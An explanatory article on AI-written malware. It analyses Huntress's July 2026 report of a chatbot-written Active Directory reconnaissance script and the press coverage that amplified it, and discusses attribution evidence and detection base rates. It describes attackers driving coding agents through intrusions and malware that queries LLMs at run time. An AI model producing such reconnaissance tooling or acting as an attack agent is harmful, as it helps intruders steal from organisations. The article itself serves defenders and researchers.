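# Malware Written with AI Chatbots: The July 2026 Warning and the Evidence

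## What did security experts warn of in July 2026?

AI-written malware is harmful software whose code came wholly or largely from a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text and code that can write either on request. ChatGPT and other chatbots run on LLMs. In July 2026, technology headlines described hackers producing malware by typing requests to a chatbot in ordinary language. The headlines were based on a single blog post, *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, from the security firm Huntress. The firm's analysts had investigated a 3 June intrusion in which someone logged in to a Windows server with stolen credentials and ran a script (a short program) that listed the network's users and computers. Traces in the script convinced the analysts that an AI had written it.

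### From one intrusion to "experts warn"

Huntress published its account on 8 July. IT Security Guru's *Huntress Uncovers ‘Vibe-Coded’ Malware Used to Map Active Directory Environments* (2026), published the same day, names Jevon Ang and Dray Agha, the analysts who recovered the script. Infosecurity Magazine also summarized Huntress's account in *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack*. SC Media followed on 9 July with a one-minute brief, *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026), which listed Infosecurity Magazine as its source.

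TechRadar's *Vibe coded threats shift again*, published on 13 July, gave the warning its familiar form. Its headline for sharing was "Experts warn hackers are using AI chatbots to write malware using natural language". The "experts" are the firm Huntress. Every quotation comes from Huntress's post, and TechRadar consulted nobody else.

Two more retellings appeared that week. *Attacker Used AI to Build Custom PowerShell Recon Malware* (Paganini, 2026) again relied on Huntress. The security firm UVCyber then issued a *Threat Advisory*, which begins by stating that "threat actors" (the industry's term for people or groups who carry out attacks) "are now using generative AI" to write such scripts, although the incident it retold involved one attacker in June. UVCyber did add a second case, which the security firm Sygnia had reported from a cloud system.

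Some news coverage made stronger claims than Huntress had. Huntress wrote that AI "isn't changing the game by any means during this incident", because the attack followed a years-old pattern. Infosecurity Magazine and IT Security Guru both reported this. TechRadar left it out and said that unsophisticated criminals can now easily write malicious code and run "devastating data breach attacks". Infosecurity Magazine called the file-matching methods of antivirus tools "useless" against the script. Huntress had argued that one-off scripts escape such methods, but its post contains no test of this script against any antivirus product.

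The six publications in eight days therefore amount to one piece of evidence, or two with Sygnia's case, though this doesn't make the original report wrong.

### Three claims in one warning

The warning bundles together three claims, and any of them could hold while another fails:

- Criminals write malware by describing in plain language what they want.
- Working this way takes less skill than making malware used to take.
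- Each program that results is unique, so defences that look for known malware miss it.

In the claim about plain language, malware means software made or used to harm a computer system, steal from it or control it without permission. Familiar examples are ransomware, which locks files until somebody pays, and infostealers, which copy saved passwords out of a browser. The word can also cover simple scripts. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, which collects official American definitions, includes one that defines malware as code intended to perform an unauthorised function with harmful effects, and it explicitly lists scripts. This matters for the Huntress case, because a network administrator might run a very similar script to take stock of the office computers, but the script is malware when an intruder uses it.

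The word "chatbot" in the headline also needs some care, because people now write software with two kinds of AI product, chatbots and coding agents. If someone asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula, it prints one, and the person pastes it into the sheet. A coding agent is an LLM set up to write, run and correct code over many steps. Given the same request, it opens the spreadsheet, enters the formula, reads any error message and tries again. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) explain in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that developers train the model to output commands such as "read this file" or "write that one" along with its code. Ordinary software around the model carries out the commands and sends back the results, in a loop. Huntress believes that its attacker used a chatbot, pasting error messages back into the chat until the script worked, but did not say which model.

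Either product can be used for vibe coding, which means making software by telling an AI in ordinary language what you want and repeating until it works. For example, a club treasurer who cannot program might ask for a tool that emails every member with unpaid dues, run it, find that it emailed the whole club, and report the problem to the AI to get a corrected version, all without reading the code. According to Hughes and colleagues, this method gets small programs running quickly and lets people who do not code build tools for personal tasks, but the code becomes tangled and harder to repair as it grows. They distinguish it from "vibe engineering", in which an experienced programmer directs the AI in small steps and knows roughly where the work should go.

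That distinction shows why the claim about skill does not follow from the claim about plain language. A capable criminal programmer may dictate code to an AI to save time. Huntress concluded that vibe coding "lowers the barrier to entry for cybercrime", but a recovered script is much better evidence of how somebody wrote it than of what that person could have done without help. Whether AI lowers the barrier also depends on the alternatives. Criminals have long been able to download finished tools, and the attacker in the June intrusion used a known open-source program to look for shared folders.

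Other researchers, working from far more material, disagree about how much AI helps low-skilled users. Hughes and colleagues, who work at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They found that low-skilled users got little out of vibe coding compared with ready-made scripts, and that the people who did benefit were mostly skilled already. Arctic Wolf, a security firm, examined 22,331 files that showed signs of AI use and concluded that novices who could not previously build working malware now can. The academics studied what people say to each other, while the firm studied files, which helps explain how their conclusions could differ.

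The claim about detection depends on how antivirus software recognises malware. The simplest method uses a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that identifies the file. Identical copies of a program have the same hash, but changing even one letter in a copy changes its hash. A security firm can send its customers a list of the hashes of known malware, and their computers can block any file whose hash is on the list.

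Signature detection recognises malware by matching it to files or code fragments already known to be bad, while behavioural detection looks at what a program does on a computer or network. Huntress wrote that the intruder's script "has never existed before" and would probably never recur in the same form, so nobody could have had a signature for it.

This is true of hashes almost by definition, but it is less certain for signatures in general. One definition from the US standards agency, in NIST's *signature*, describes a set of characteristics that can identify known malware "and some new variants" of it, so a new script that borrows an old fragment may still match. Arctic Wolf observes that a meaningful share of malware reuses fragments or infrastructure, so it keeps signatures as the first layer of its recommended defence. A script that a person writes by hand for one job is also just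 as new to an antivirus program as one from a chatbot, but AI could let attackers produce such scripts more cheaply and more often.

Huntress advised watching for attempts to list a network's users, because an attacker who wants that list has to query the network for it, whoever wrote the code. The firm did not argue that defences in general have failed.

### Malware that AI wrote, malware that calls AI, and malware that borrows its name

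Terms such as "AI malware" and "AI-enabled malware" cover at least three different things, and much of the confusion in public discussion comes from grouping them together.

The Huntress script is an example of AI-written malware. The LLM generated the code before the attack. The finished script contained no AI and would have run the same way if a person had written it.

AI-calling malware sends requests to an LLM while it runs. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes one such program, CLOSEDQUORUM, which is built to steal login details and cryptocurrency. Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, found it with a new tool for tracing AI use in malware. On an infected Windows machine, the program queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini before choosing its next action, and it has no built-in way for a human to give it orders once it is running, according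 to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). Talos could not establish whether anyone had used it on a real target. Such programs seem to be scarce. Fetterman counted roughly nine named families in the published cases, including research demonstrations, and the new tool found about 20 further examples.

A phone program called PROMPTSPY works on the same principle. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of what is on the victim's screen and turns the reply into taps and swipes. Because the program depended on Google's service, Google could act against it directly, and it disabled the assets connected with the operation. When a model has only written a script, the AI company can close the account of whoever asked for it, but the script still works. Cutting off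 access is also less effective against CLOSEDQUORUM, which can switch to the other three services when one is unavailable.

AI-branded malware may involve no AI. Its makers put the name of a popular AI product on an ordinary malicious program because people are eager to download such products. A fake ChatGPT installer does real harm to its victims, but it isn't evidence that criminals write code with ChatGPT.

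Published totals regularly combine these three kinds. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used deliberately broad criteria to gather 405 samples for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). They include ransomware driven by an LLM, code generated by an LLM, and cryptocurrency miners that merely had "ChatGPT" in the filename. Unit 42 was open about this, but people who see the figure 405 in a news story will probably not learn that it includes the miners. Arctic Wolf's much larger collection of 22,331 files combines AI-written files with files that show signs of calling an LLM as they run. The latter make up about 8%, or some 1,800 files. Google Threat Intelligence Group uses "AI-enabled malware" for PROMPTSPY and for CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two programs used against Ukrainian organisations in which AI supplied only filler code to disguise the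 harmful part. The July warning concerned only AI-written malware, so a figure can support it only if it excludes the other two kinds.

### Who publishes the evidence, and what they sell

Nearly all the public evidence on this subject comes from companies that sell protection. Huntress ends its post by telling defenders to give up "rigid, signature-based thinking" and embrace behavioural analytics. Shortly before that, it recommends its own SIEM, a product that collects and searches the activity records of a customer's computers, as able to catch this kind of attack. Arctic Wolf warns that signatures struggle to keep up with AI-assisted development, then describes one of its own products, which it says does not rely on signatures.

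Hughes and colleagues call case studies from security firms and the security press "far from objective sources of primary data", because the firms have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. They add that the firms generally don't share the underlying data.

Security firms can also profit from reassuring customers. Unit 42, whose study lists Palo Alto Networks products at the top and bottom, reports that most of the samples were experiments or tests, and that the company's products blocked every sample that would otherwise have reached a customer. A firm can benefit from telling customers that the products they have already bought protect them, as well as from telling them that the danger is new. Discounting every finding that suits its publisher would therefore exclude both the alarming and the reassuring reports, leaving very little evidence.

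It makes more sense to check what each firm counted as AI-written, whether its files came from victims' computers or from public malware collections, and whether an outsider can repeat any of the analysis. Security firms see things that nobody else does, including university researchers, because their software runs on the machines under attack. The doubts raised by Hughes and colleagues are also limited, because they studied what people write in underground forums and channels and left out organised crime groups and government hackers.

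Huntress is more open about its evidence than most. It published the full recovered script, so any programmer can examine the traces that its analysts attributed to an AI. It has not identified the attacker, and it has no record of the chatbot conversation that it believes took place.

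## What happened in the intrusion behind the warning?

On 3 June 2026 the attacker used a stolen username and password to connect to one of the victim's Windows servers through Remote Desktop, a Windows feature for controlling one computer from another. Huntress thinks the attacker first came through the organisation's VPN, the encrypted gateway that staff use to reach the office network from home. Huntress did not say who stole the login or how.

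Break-ins with stolen logins are common and don't require AI. In its review of July threats, Huntress (2026) described a separate campaign in which attackers tried stolen credentials on the remote-access gateways of dozens of unrelated organisations. The firm confirmed about 30 compromises.

Within minutes of logging in to the server in June, the attacker copied a script onto it and ran it to list the network's users, computers and groups. About half an hour later they brought in s5cmd, a legitimate program for moving files quickly to and from Amazon's online storage. Huntress often sees attackers use it to steal data. The attacker then ran SharpShares, a known tool that finds shared folders on a network, and set it to skip the standard administrative folders to find other places where users keep files. SharpShares only finds folders, although Infosecurity Magazine said both programs took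 data out.

How the intrusion ended is not public. Huntress did not name a victim, say how much data was stolen or mention a ransom demand. TechRadar wrote that the attackers were "spotted and kicked out", but Huntress did not report this. The theft itself is partly an inference, because Huntress wrote of the attacker "securing the initial payload" from the server before looking for more but did not describe any particular files leaving the network.

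### Why the attacker listed the accounts first

The script collected its lists from Active Directory, Microsoft's directory for Windows networks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and mitigating Active Directory compromises* explains that the directory has an entry for each user and for every server and workstation that has joined the network. Windows uses these entries to decide who may log in and what they may open. When an employee types a password into an office computer, the computer checks it with a domain controller, a server that holds a copy of the directory. According to CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, Active Directory is the most widely used system for controlling logins and access in company networks, and attackers routinely target it.

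An intruder who has just logged in may know only one account and one server. The directory can show which accounts belong to administrators, what the other machines are called, and which other networks accept this one's accounts. An ordinary user's account can read most of this by default, because office software constantly looks up people and machines. The stolen account could probably already read the information the script requested, so the script did not have to break through any protection.

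Intruders want the map because the directory is a valuable target. Whoever controls it gains privileged access to every system and user it manages, as NSA (2024), the American signals intelligence agency, warned when it co-published the Australian guidance. Microsoft's *Impersonating IT support threat actors turn remote session into enterprise wide access* (2026) describes a campaign that followed the usual order. The attackers posed as technical support, got onto an employee's computer, surveyed the directory, and then moved across the network towards the domain controllers.

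The June attacker's script located a domain controller to query it, but Huntress described no attempt to take one over and no later step that clearly depended on the lists. The attacker took data from the server they were already using, then searched for shared folders with a separate tool. The script may have contributed little to this theft.

### How the analysts recovered the script

The attacker's script was written in PowerShell, a command language included with Windows that administrators use to automate routine work. Windows can record the text of PowerShell scripts in blocks as it runs them. Huntress's log-collecting product had gathered these blocks from the server, and the company's analysts pieced them together into the complete script, then ran it in a laboratory to see what it produced.

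The log let the analysts read the program's title, comments and on-screen messages exactly as they appeared in the attacker's copy. Investigators often have less evidence, because many malicious programs reach them only in compiled form, as machine instructions without the programmer's comments and layout.

The recovered script identified a domain controller, then collected lists of users, computers, groups and trusts (the links through which one network accepts another's accounts). It saved these as spreadsheet files, including a separate list of users with email addresses. Finally, it wrote a summary page and compressed everything into a single archive, which would be easy to copy out of the network.

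### Four signs of an AI author

Huntress called the script "undeniably AI-generated" and gave four reasons.

The first was its title, "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED" (AD stands for Active Directory). Because of this title, Huntress believes the attacker went back and forth with a chatbot until the script worked. Paganini added that nobody writing a tool for their own use would choose such a title. However, someone offering a script to strangers on a forum might choose one like it.

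Huntress gave more weight to a made-up server name in the script, of the kind that sample code uses to show where readers should put their own. The attacker had left it unchanged. Paganini noted that the script would have used this name only if all its other ways of finding the server had failed, so the mistake probably had no effect. The leftover name is good evidence that the attacker ran code without adapting it, but weaker evidence about who wrote the code, since tutorials and forum answers often contain example names too.

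The made-up name was part of the third oddity, a sequence of five methods for finding one domain controller. Huntress argued that a human programmer would pick the best one or two, while an AI told to make sure the search didn't fail would write out every method it could generate. Huntress supplied that instruction to illustrate how the redundancy could have arisen, and nobody recovered one like it.

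Huntress's last reason for thinking that AI wrote the script was its decorative output. The script printed its progress in cyan, green, red and yellow, then produced a neatly formatted web page summarising what it had stolen. Huntress could see no reason for a thief to want this and supposed that the AI had added it unasked, though the analysts admitted to liking colourful output themselves.

The file was called "Untitled1". Microsoft's PowerShell editor gives that name to any new file, so the name doesn't show where the contents came from. Huntress had not used it as a clue, but Paganini took the name as a sign that someone had copied code out of a chat window and saved it without renaming it.

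Each of the four signs could have an explanation other than AI, but all four appear in one short script, which makes an AI author likely. No publication that covered the case proposed a different author.

The use of a chatbot is a further inference, since Huntress named no model and recovered no conversation. A coding agent could also have produced a version marked as fixed, or the attacker might have obtained the finished script from someone else who had used an AI. Other cases have better evidence. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco Talos researchers studied prompt histories that hackers had accidentally exposed, and could name the products involved, including Claude Code and Codex.

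### Is a list of accounts malware?

Huntress found nothing in the script that damages a computer or locks files, and administrators openly share software that does similar work. *ADReportingTools* (Hicks, 2021), for example, is a set of PowerShell commands that gather information from Active Directory and turn it into reports. This makes the polished summary page less surprising. An AI asked for a directory script may have written what an administrator would want, and it would have had little reason to suspect a break-in.

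The research organisation MITRE keeps a public catalogue of the software that attackers use. It separates "tools", which a defender or an attacker might use, from "malware", which is meant for malicious purposes. MITRE's *AdFind* (2020) classifies AdFind, a well-known program for querying Active Directory, as a tool. It also lists twelve groups that have used the program, including the ransomware gangs Akira and Play, and APT29, a group of Russian government hackers.

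By that test, the June script is malware if the attacker had it made for break-ins, but the same text is a tool if the attacker found it in an administrator's folder. On Huntress's reading, the attacker requested the script, so "malware" is a defensible label.

"Malware" is still a misleading word for a headline, because most readers will picture ransomware or a program that steals passwords. Writing an inventory of accounts is a routine office task. The June case cannot show whether a chatbot would write something harmful in anyone's hands, or whether the result would work.

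### What the attacker would have lost without AI

In the evidence Huntress published, AI's only contribution was one reconnaissance script. It did not supply the stolen login, and the programs for copying data and finding shared folders were already available for anyone to download. The attacker also followed an old plan, which was to log in, look around, take what was there and come back for more. The attacker could have asked a chatbot for advice about any of this, but Huntress reported no sign of it.

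AI played a much larger part in the later ConnectWise attack. Microsoft concluded that an AI agent had driven it, and Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* reports that the firm's own records are consistent with that conclusion and show an operator steering scripted tools. Nobody has made a comparable claim about the June intrusion.

The script also wasn't hard to replace. AdFind is free and can list a network's users, groups, computers, trusts and subnets (sections of the network), which covers most of what the script collected. prashant3535's *ADRecon* describes another free tool, which gathers information about Active Directory and, like the script, produces a report, giving an overall picture of the network. Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome*, an index of open-source software, dates the ADRecon project to November 2017, five years before ChatGPT.

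Attackers can also use BloodHound, which maps the relationships between accounts and machines. Defenders use it too, and the trade publication The Stack noted that the agencies behind the Australian guidance recommend that companies use it to secure their own directories. Criminals have also used custom scripts for this purpose. MITRE's *Command and Scripting Interpreter* records that Black Basta, a ransomware operation, used PowerShell scripts to survey its victims' networks.

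A new script is harder for security products to recognise than these programs. Huntress pointed out that the products immediately recognise SharpHound, BloodHound's data collector, whereas nobody had a signature for the June script. An attacker might well have chosen a new script for that reason. But this attacker went on to run SharpShares, which defenders also know, so they either did not care much about recognition or had not thought it through.

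AI may also have made the job easier. A person using AdFind has to learn its options, while a chatbot accepts requests in ordinary language and can explain errors, which could help a beginner a great deal. But this attacker could probably have learned to use AdFind, since they managed to use s5cmd, which is also a command-line program, and to give SharpShares a sensible filter.

It is less clear that AI saved time. If Huntress is right about the title, the attacker needed several rounds of errors and corrections to get a script that worked, and downloading an existing tool would probably have been quicker. The attacker ran the script within minutes of logging in, which left little time for a long exchange with a chatbot, so they more likely had it ready beforehand.

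In that case, the script may have been used on more than one victim. Huntress described such scripts as "single-use", but it reported nothing in this one that was specific to the organisation under attack, and even the server name was a generic example. The same file could have run on many Windows networks, and an attacker who had finally got it working would have had good reason to keep it. Huntress reported no other sighting, so it is unknown whether anyone used the script again.

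### "Highly capable" and "noisy"

Huntress drew two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. Early in its post, it stressed that AI was not changing the game in this incident. At the end, it wrote that vibe coding allows "unsophisticated actors to generate highly capable, evasive tooling on the fly". In between, it said that the script made no attempt to hide what it was doing. It also called the script "highly aggressive, noisy", meaning that the script made many requests that someone monitoring the network could notice.

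"Evasive" is accurate only in the sense that the file was new, as Huntress's post shows its own product identifying the activity. "Highly capable" is harder to defend, because free programs had done the same job for years. "On the fly" is hard to reconcile with the attacker having the script ready within minutes.

The evidence is mixed on whether the attacker was unskilled or just in a hurry. TechRadar reasoned that the attacker probably had little skill, because careful criminals avoid noise. The unedited server name also suggests this. But Huntress described the whole attack as putting speed and aggression ahead of stealth, and a competent thief can make that choice when the aim is to grab files and leave. The attacker also had a valid login and used suitable programs in a sensible order.

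Huntress had been more sceptical about what AI does for weak attackers a few months earlier. In Huntress' *Reflecting on AI in 2025*, the firm described several intrusions with scripts that it judged to be AI-generated, and some of the scripts simply did not work. At a non-profit organisation, an attacker tried to steal passwords from the backup software, but the script failed to run. In another case, an intruder needed three attempts:

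- The first script looked for logins to the accounting program QuickBooks. It was supposed to send them out through the messaging service Telegram but contained nothing that could send a message.
- A day later, the intruder tried a version for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It still searched for QuickBooks data, so it reported Coinbase results while collecting nothing.
- The third version, aimed at customers of Chase bank, worked.

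Writing about another of these intrusions, in which it had removed the attacker early, Huntress said that "adversary skill gaps cannot be compensated for by AI". Its conclusion in July 2026 was nearly the opposite. The models available to attackers improved in between, which could justify a change of mind, but the June script is poor evidence for one. It had an easier job than the scripts that failed, because an intruder with a valid account can read a directory without any trickery. In August, Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* again found that what attackers get out of AI depends largely on the skill they already have.

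In its own review of July, Huntress made the more modest claim that AI is turning "mediocre operators into script factories", while the stages of an attack remain the same. In other words, attackers can produce more scripts, more easily, to do familiar jobs. This is a more plausible description of the June case than "highly capable, evasive tooling", although a single recovered script cannot show that anyone is producing scripts in large numbers.

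## How can investigators tell that AI wrote a piece of malware?

Huntress had only the script when it inferred from four oddities that AI had written it. Investigators sometimes have better evidence, such as an AI company's records of what an account requested, or the conversation logs that a coding agent leaves on an attacker's computer. Company records are the strongest proof that a model wrote a particular program. Logs are nearly as strong, and they can reveal more about what the attacker did next. Marks in the code are much weaker evidence, but the largest count of AI-written malware depends on them because analysts often have only the file.

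### An AI company's records

When someone uses a chatbot or coding agent through a company's servers, the company receives the request and its model produces the reply, so nobody has to guess the code's origin from its style. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used records of these exchanges to study 832 accounts that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had banned for malicious hacking. Automated filters and the company's investigators found the accounts. The team summarised what each user had done with Claude and sorted the activity by technique.

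Investigators often can't trace the code once it leaves the service. Guru and colleagues give the example of a user who clearly means harm and builds working malware with Claude, but leaves no evidence of using it on anyone. The record of the conversation would prove that AI wrote the malware, but wouldn't show whether it ever had a victim.

An AI account may also belong to someone other than the person using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who stole a victim's API key, a code that lets software use an AI model at the key owner's expense. They used it for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations, so tracing those requests to the key's owner would have led investigators to a victim.

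Each company sees only its own service, and a model running on the attacker's own computer leaves no company record. Outsiders also depend on what the company chooses to publish. Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify. Anthropic chose its most notable cases for the other report and warned that they were not typical. Neither publication can show what share of all malware comes from AI.

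### Conversation logs on an attacker's machine

Coding agents keep a history of prompts on the computers where they run, and Cisco Talos based its study on such histories. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an unusually full set that researchers at OALABS obtained. The attacker had copied two coding agents onto a server he had broken into. The server's owner discovered the intrusion, downloaded the attacker's whole working folder and gave it to the researchers.

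The folder held more than 1,000 sessions, with the attacker's prompts, the tools that the agents ran, and the models' intermediate reasoning. The researchers could use these records to trace a request to the code that the agent wrote and the break-in where it ran that code, which they could not have done from a recovered script alone.

The logs also helped identify the attacker. His copy of Claude Code had previously belonged to a software developer, so account details alone might have led investigators to the wrong person. But he had asked Claude to edit his résumé, which contained his full name and education history, and he later revealed his home internet address. Help Net Security noted that nothing in the collection confirmed that he had made any money.

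Other logs leave more basic questions open. In one case, Cisco Talos found AI conversations throughout the server of someone who was secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers, but none were about the mining tools. The attacker may have used AI to write those tools or only for other work on the server. In another case, the logs showed that an AI drafted emails for a bulk-mail campaign, but not whether anyone sent them. Talos also struggled to distinguish criminals from paid security testers, because both tell the model they have permission.

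Logs are weaker evidence than company records because they sit on a machine the attacker controls, where files can go missing or be altered. They also over-represent people who make mistakes, such as the hackers who accidentally exposed the histories that Talos studied.

### Marks in the code

An analyst without records or logs can still examine the program itself. Arctic Wolf used YARA rules to do this for very large numbers of files. A YARA rule lists pieces of text or other features to search for and sets a condition, such as "at least two of these must appear". The YARA program then reports every file that meets the condition. A rule can also match files the analyst wasn't looking for, just as a mailbox search for "invoice" and "overdue" can return newsletters about bookkeeping along with unpaid bills.

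Arctic Wolf based its rules on habits that it had seen in code from LLMs:

- Tutorial-style comments. Comments are notes in a program that the computer ignores. Programmers often write few of them, while an LLM may explain every line as though teaching a class. One rule searched for files with more commentary than code.
- Numbered steps, often under headings in the plain-text formatting that chatbots use.
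- Emoji, in comments or elsewhere in the code. Two emoji rules produced 39% of all the matches.
- Source references from a web search. When the DeepSeek chatbot searches the web, it puts the word "citation" and a number in brackets after a statement. Arctic Wolf found these markers inside malicious programs.

The DeepSeek markers are far better evidence than the emoji, because a human programmer has almost no reason to type such a marker. *A Defender's Field Guide to Spotting AI in Attacks*, from the security firm ReliaQuest, puts similar weight on code that calls for a nonexistent software library, since LLMs sometimes invent names. Arctic Wolf found scripts with this fault, which crashed before doing any harm. The guide also lists scraps of chatbot conversation, such as an apology for refusing a request. It treats most other signs as persuasive only in combination.

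The security firm Symantec relied on such a combination in *PureRAT*, which examines scripts from a criminal who sent fake job offers to spread malware. Almost every step in one script had a detailed comment in Vietnamese, although malicious files usually contain few or no comments. Another version had emoji, and a third program had numbered steps and a reminder to paste in a missing piece of code. Symantec concluded that AI had "very likely" written them, which is more cautious than Huntress's "undeniably".

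Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat research at HUMAN Security, described the same signs in a November interview with Zorz (2026), *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*. She said that compiling a program removes its comments, so an analyst might have only the status messages to examine, which can look suspiciously uniform and well spelled. She added that not all code with these features comes from AI. Leftover placeholder names, one of the signs in the Huntress script, appeared in malware long before chatbots existed, because criminals copied sample code from the internet.

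Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, told the security firm Expel that he had identified the exact AI model behind a government hacking group's code. Scholes (2026) reports this in *AI malware* but doesn't explain how Hutchins identified the model or say whether anything confirmed his answer. His claim is plausible because models have distinct styles. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) cites an experiment that matched C programs to the right model 94.5% of the time. But that experiment had only five models to choose from, while a file from a real attack could come from any model, from several, or from a person.

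Software trained to recognise AI code can be misled by comments, which is a reason for caution about relying on them. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes a detector that classified a very short human-written function as AI work, partly because it had no comments. It classified a heavily commented function from GPT-4 as human work because it resembled a tutorial. Arctic Wolf's rules would lean towards a human author in the first case and AI in the second. *AICD Bench* (2026) warns that published accuracy figures are usually too optimistic, because most tests leave out unfamiliar models, unfamiliar programming languages and deliberately disguised code.

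### Why most matches can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate rule can produce mostly false matches when AI-written malware is rare. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a collection holds 1,000 malicious scripts, 50 written by AI and 950 by people. A rule that flags 70% of the AI-written scripts and 10% of the others would flag 35 scripts correctly and 95 wrongly, so only 27% of its 130 matches would be correct. Someone who counted every match as AI-written would report that AI wrote 13% of the collection, when the true share is 5%.

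The wrong matches outnumber the right ones because there are so many more human-written scripts for the rule to misjudge. With the same rule and a different mixture of scripts, the result changes:

| AI-written scripts, out of 1,000 | Scripts that the rule flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 130 | 27% |
| 250 | 250 | 70% |
| 500 | 400 | 88% |

With 250 AI-written scripts, the rule misses 75 and wrongly matches 75 others, so its total happens to be correct. With 500, it counts too few. The number of matches may therefore be too high or too low, and a reader cannot tell which without knowing how often the rule errs.

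An analyst who knows both error rates can correct the total. In the original example, the rule flags 13% of the collection. Subtracting the 10% false-match rate leaves 3%. Dividing that by 60%, the difference between the rule's 70% and 10% rates, gives the true share of 5%. The analyst still can't tell which 35 of the 130 flagged scripts came from AI.

Researchers can measure the false-match rate by testing a detector on code written before AI tools became common. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) did this for ordinary software. Its detector wrongly flagged about 9% to 10% of short blocks of human code and 17% of single lines, but its error rate for whole files was roughly a tenth of its rate for blocks. If the imaginary rule wrongly flagged only 1% of human-written scripts, nearly four in five of its matches would be correct.

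A security firm could run its YARA rules on malware from before ChatGPT in the same way, but Arctic Wolf published no such test. Its analysts examined 92 of the matching files by hand, which they chose partly for their unusual behaviour and distinctive markings. This sample is useful for learning what the malware does, but it cannot show how often the rules were wrong across the other 22,000 or so files.

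### Careful criminals and honest programmers

Even a rule with no false matches would distort the picture of who uses AI, because it would find only the people who leave signs of it in their code. Someone who tidies the code before using it may remove the comments and emoji without even thinking about detection, and ReliaQuest expects attackers to clean up the easiest signs as they become well known. Software detectors can also miss disguised AI code. *Droid* (2025) found that when its detectors misjudged AI code made to look human, they usually labelled it human.

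The AI-written malware that investigators identify therefore tends to come from careless authors. This matters for the claim that AI helps the unskilled, because investigators would find much the same clumsy scripts whether experts avoided AI or used it and removed the signs. Logs have a similar bias. One attacker asked a stolen copy of Claude to improve his résumé, which a more cautious attacker would probably not have done.

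Counts of legitimate AI use show that searching for only one kind of trace can miss a lot. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searched more than 180 million software projects for several kinds of trace. Searching only for the official accounts that coding agents use to submit work would have undercounted the use of Claude Code by a factor of 30.

The same research shows that ordinary software also carries signs of AI, so those signs are not evidence of malice. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimated that AI wrote over 30% of new Python functions (small units of code) by American programmers by the end of 2024. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reported that between 15% and 19% of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub had traces of coding agents in October 2025, and that the share was growing steeply. A company's own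 maintenance script may now contain the same numbered steps and emoji as an intruder's script.

A rise in AI-style malware does not necessarily mean that AI has drawn new people into crime, because criminals will probably use more AI if programmers in general do. Files in malware collections also do not always come from criminals. The Unit 42 collection, for example, includes many tests and experiments.

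AI may also have written only part of a program. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) notes that programmers often mix AI-generated code with their own and do not always record which is which. An emoji in a comment might come from an AI that wrote the whole program or from one that tidied up ten lines, and a YARA rule would match it either way.

### Why AI makes attackers harder to identify

Attribution means working out which group carried out an attack. Investigators have long used coding style as one clue, along with the attackers' language, servers and usual targets, as the security publication Assured (2025) explains. A programmer who always names things in the same odd way can unintentionally link two attacks years apart.

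When an LLM writes the code, the model's usual patterns replace some of those personal habits. If a government spy and a teenage thief use the same model, their programs may have the same comments, layout and structure. Arctic Wolf warns that this makes it harder to distinguish state-backed groups from ordinary criminals. Identifying the model, as Hutchins did, does not show who used it, because a popular model has millions of users.

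Code quality is becoming a less useful clue too. Neat, well-organised code once suggested a disciplined team, but ReliaQuest points out that it can now just as easily suggest an AI. Anthropic no longer considers an operation's sophistication a reliable sign of who is behind it. It describes individuals running campaigns alone that it thinks would have needed several skilled people a year earlier.

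AI can also help one group imitate another. In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, Flores, Huq and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro gave an AI the firm's own published analysis of an espionage group's tools. Its code resembled the originals as far as the analysis had described them, but still needed expert work. Attackers planted false clues before AI. Flores and colleagues mention North Korean groups that added Russian text to their programs. They advise investigators to focus on an attacker's aims and targets, which might make false clues harder to plant.

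AI-written code can still contain clues about the person behind it. The comments in the fake-job scripts were in Vietnamese, and Symantec found passwords and an account name that played on the name of a district in Hanoi. Symantec concluded from these clues that the attacker was based in Vietnam. Language alone is weaker evidence of where an attacker lives. Cisco Talos was confident that the cryptocurrency-mining attacker it studied spoke Turkish, because he wrote to the AI in colloquial Turkish, but it was much less sure that he lived in Turkey.

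## What have criminals been found doing with AI since 2023?

Criminals began trying to write malware with ChatGPT within weeks of its release, and they have since used AI for many other things. In 2023 the evidence was mostly forum posts and advertisements, whose writers had reasons to exaggerate. By 2026 researchers also had AI companies' records and attackers' conversation logs.

### A short history, 2023 to 2025

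By July 2026, security researchers had been giving similar warnings for three and a half years. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In early January 2023, Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023) described three examples of ChatGPT use from criminal forums, all posted in late December.

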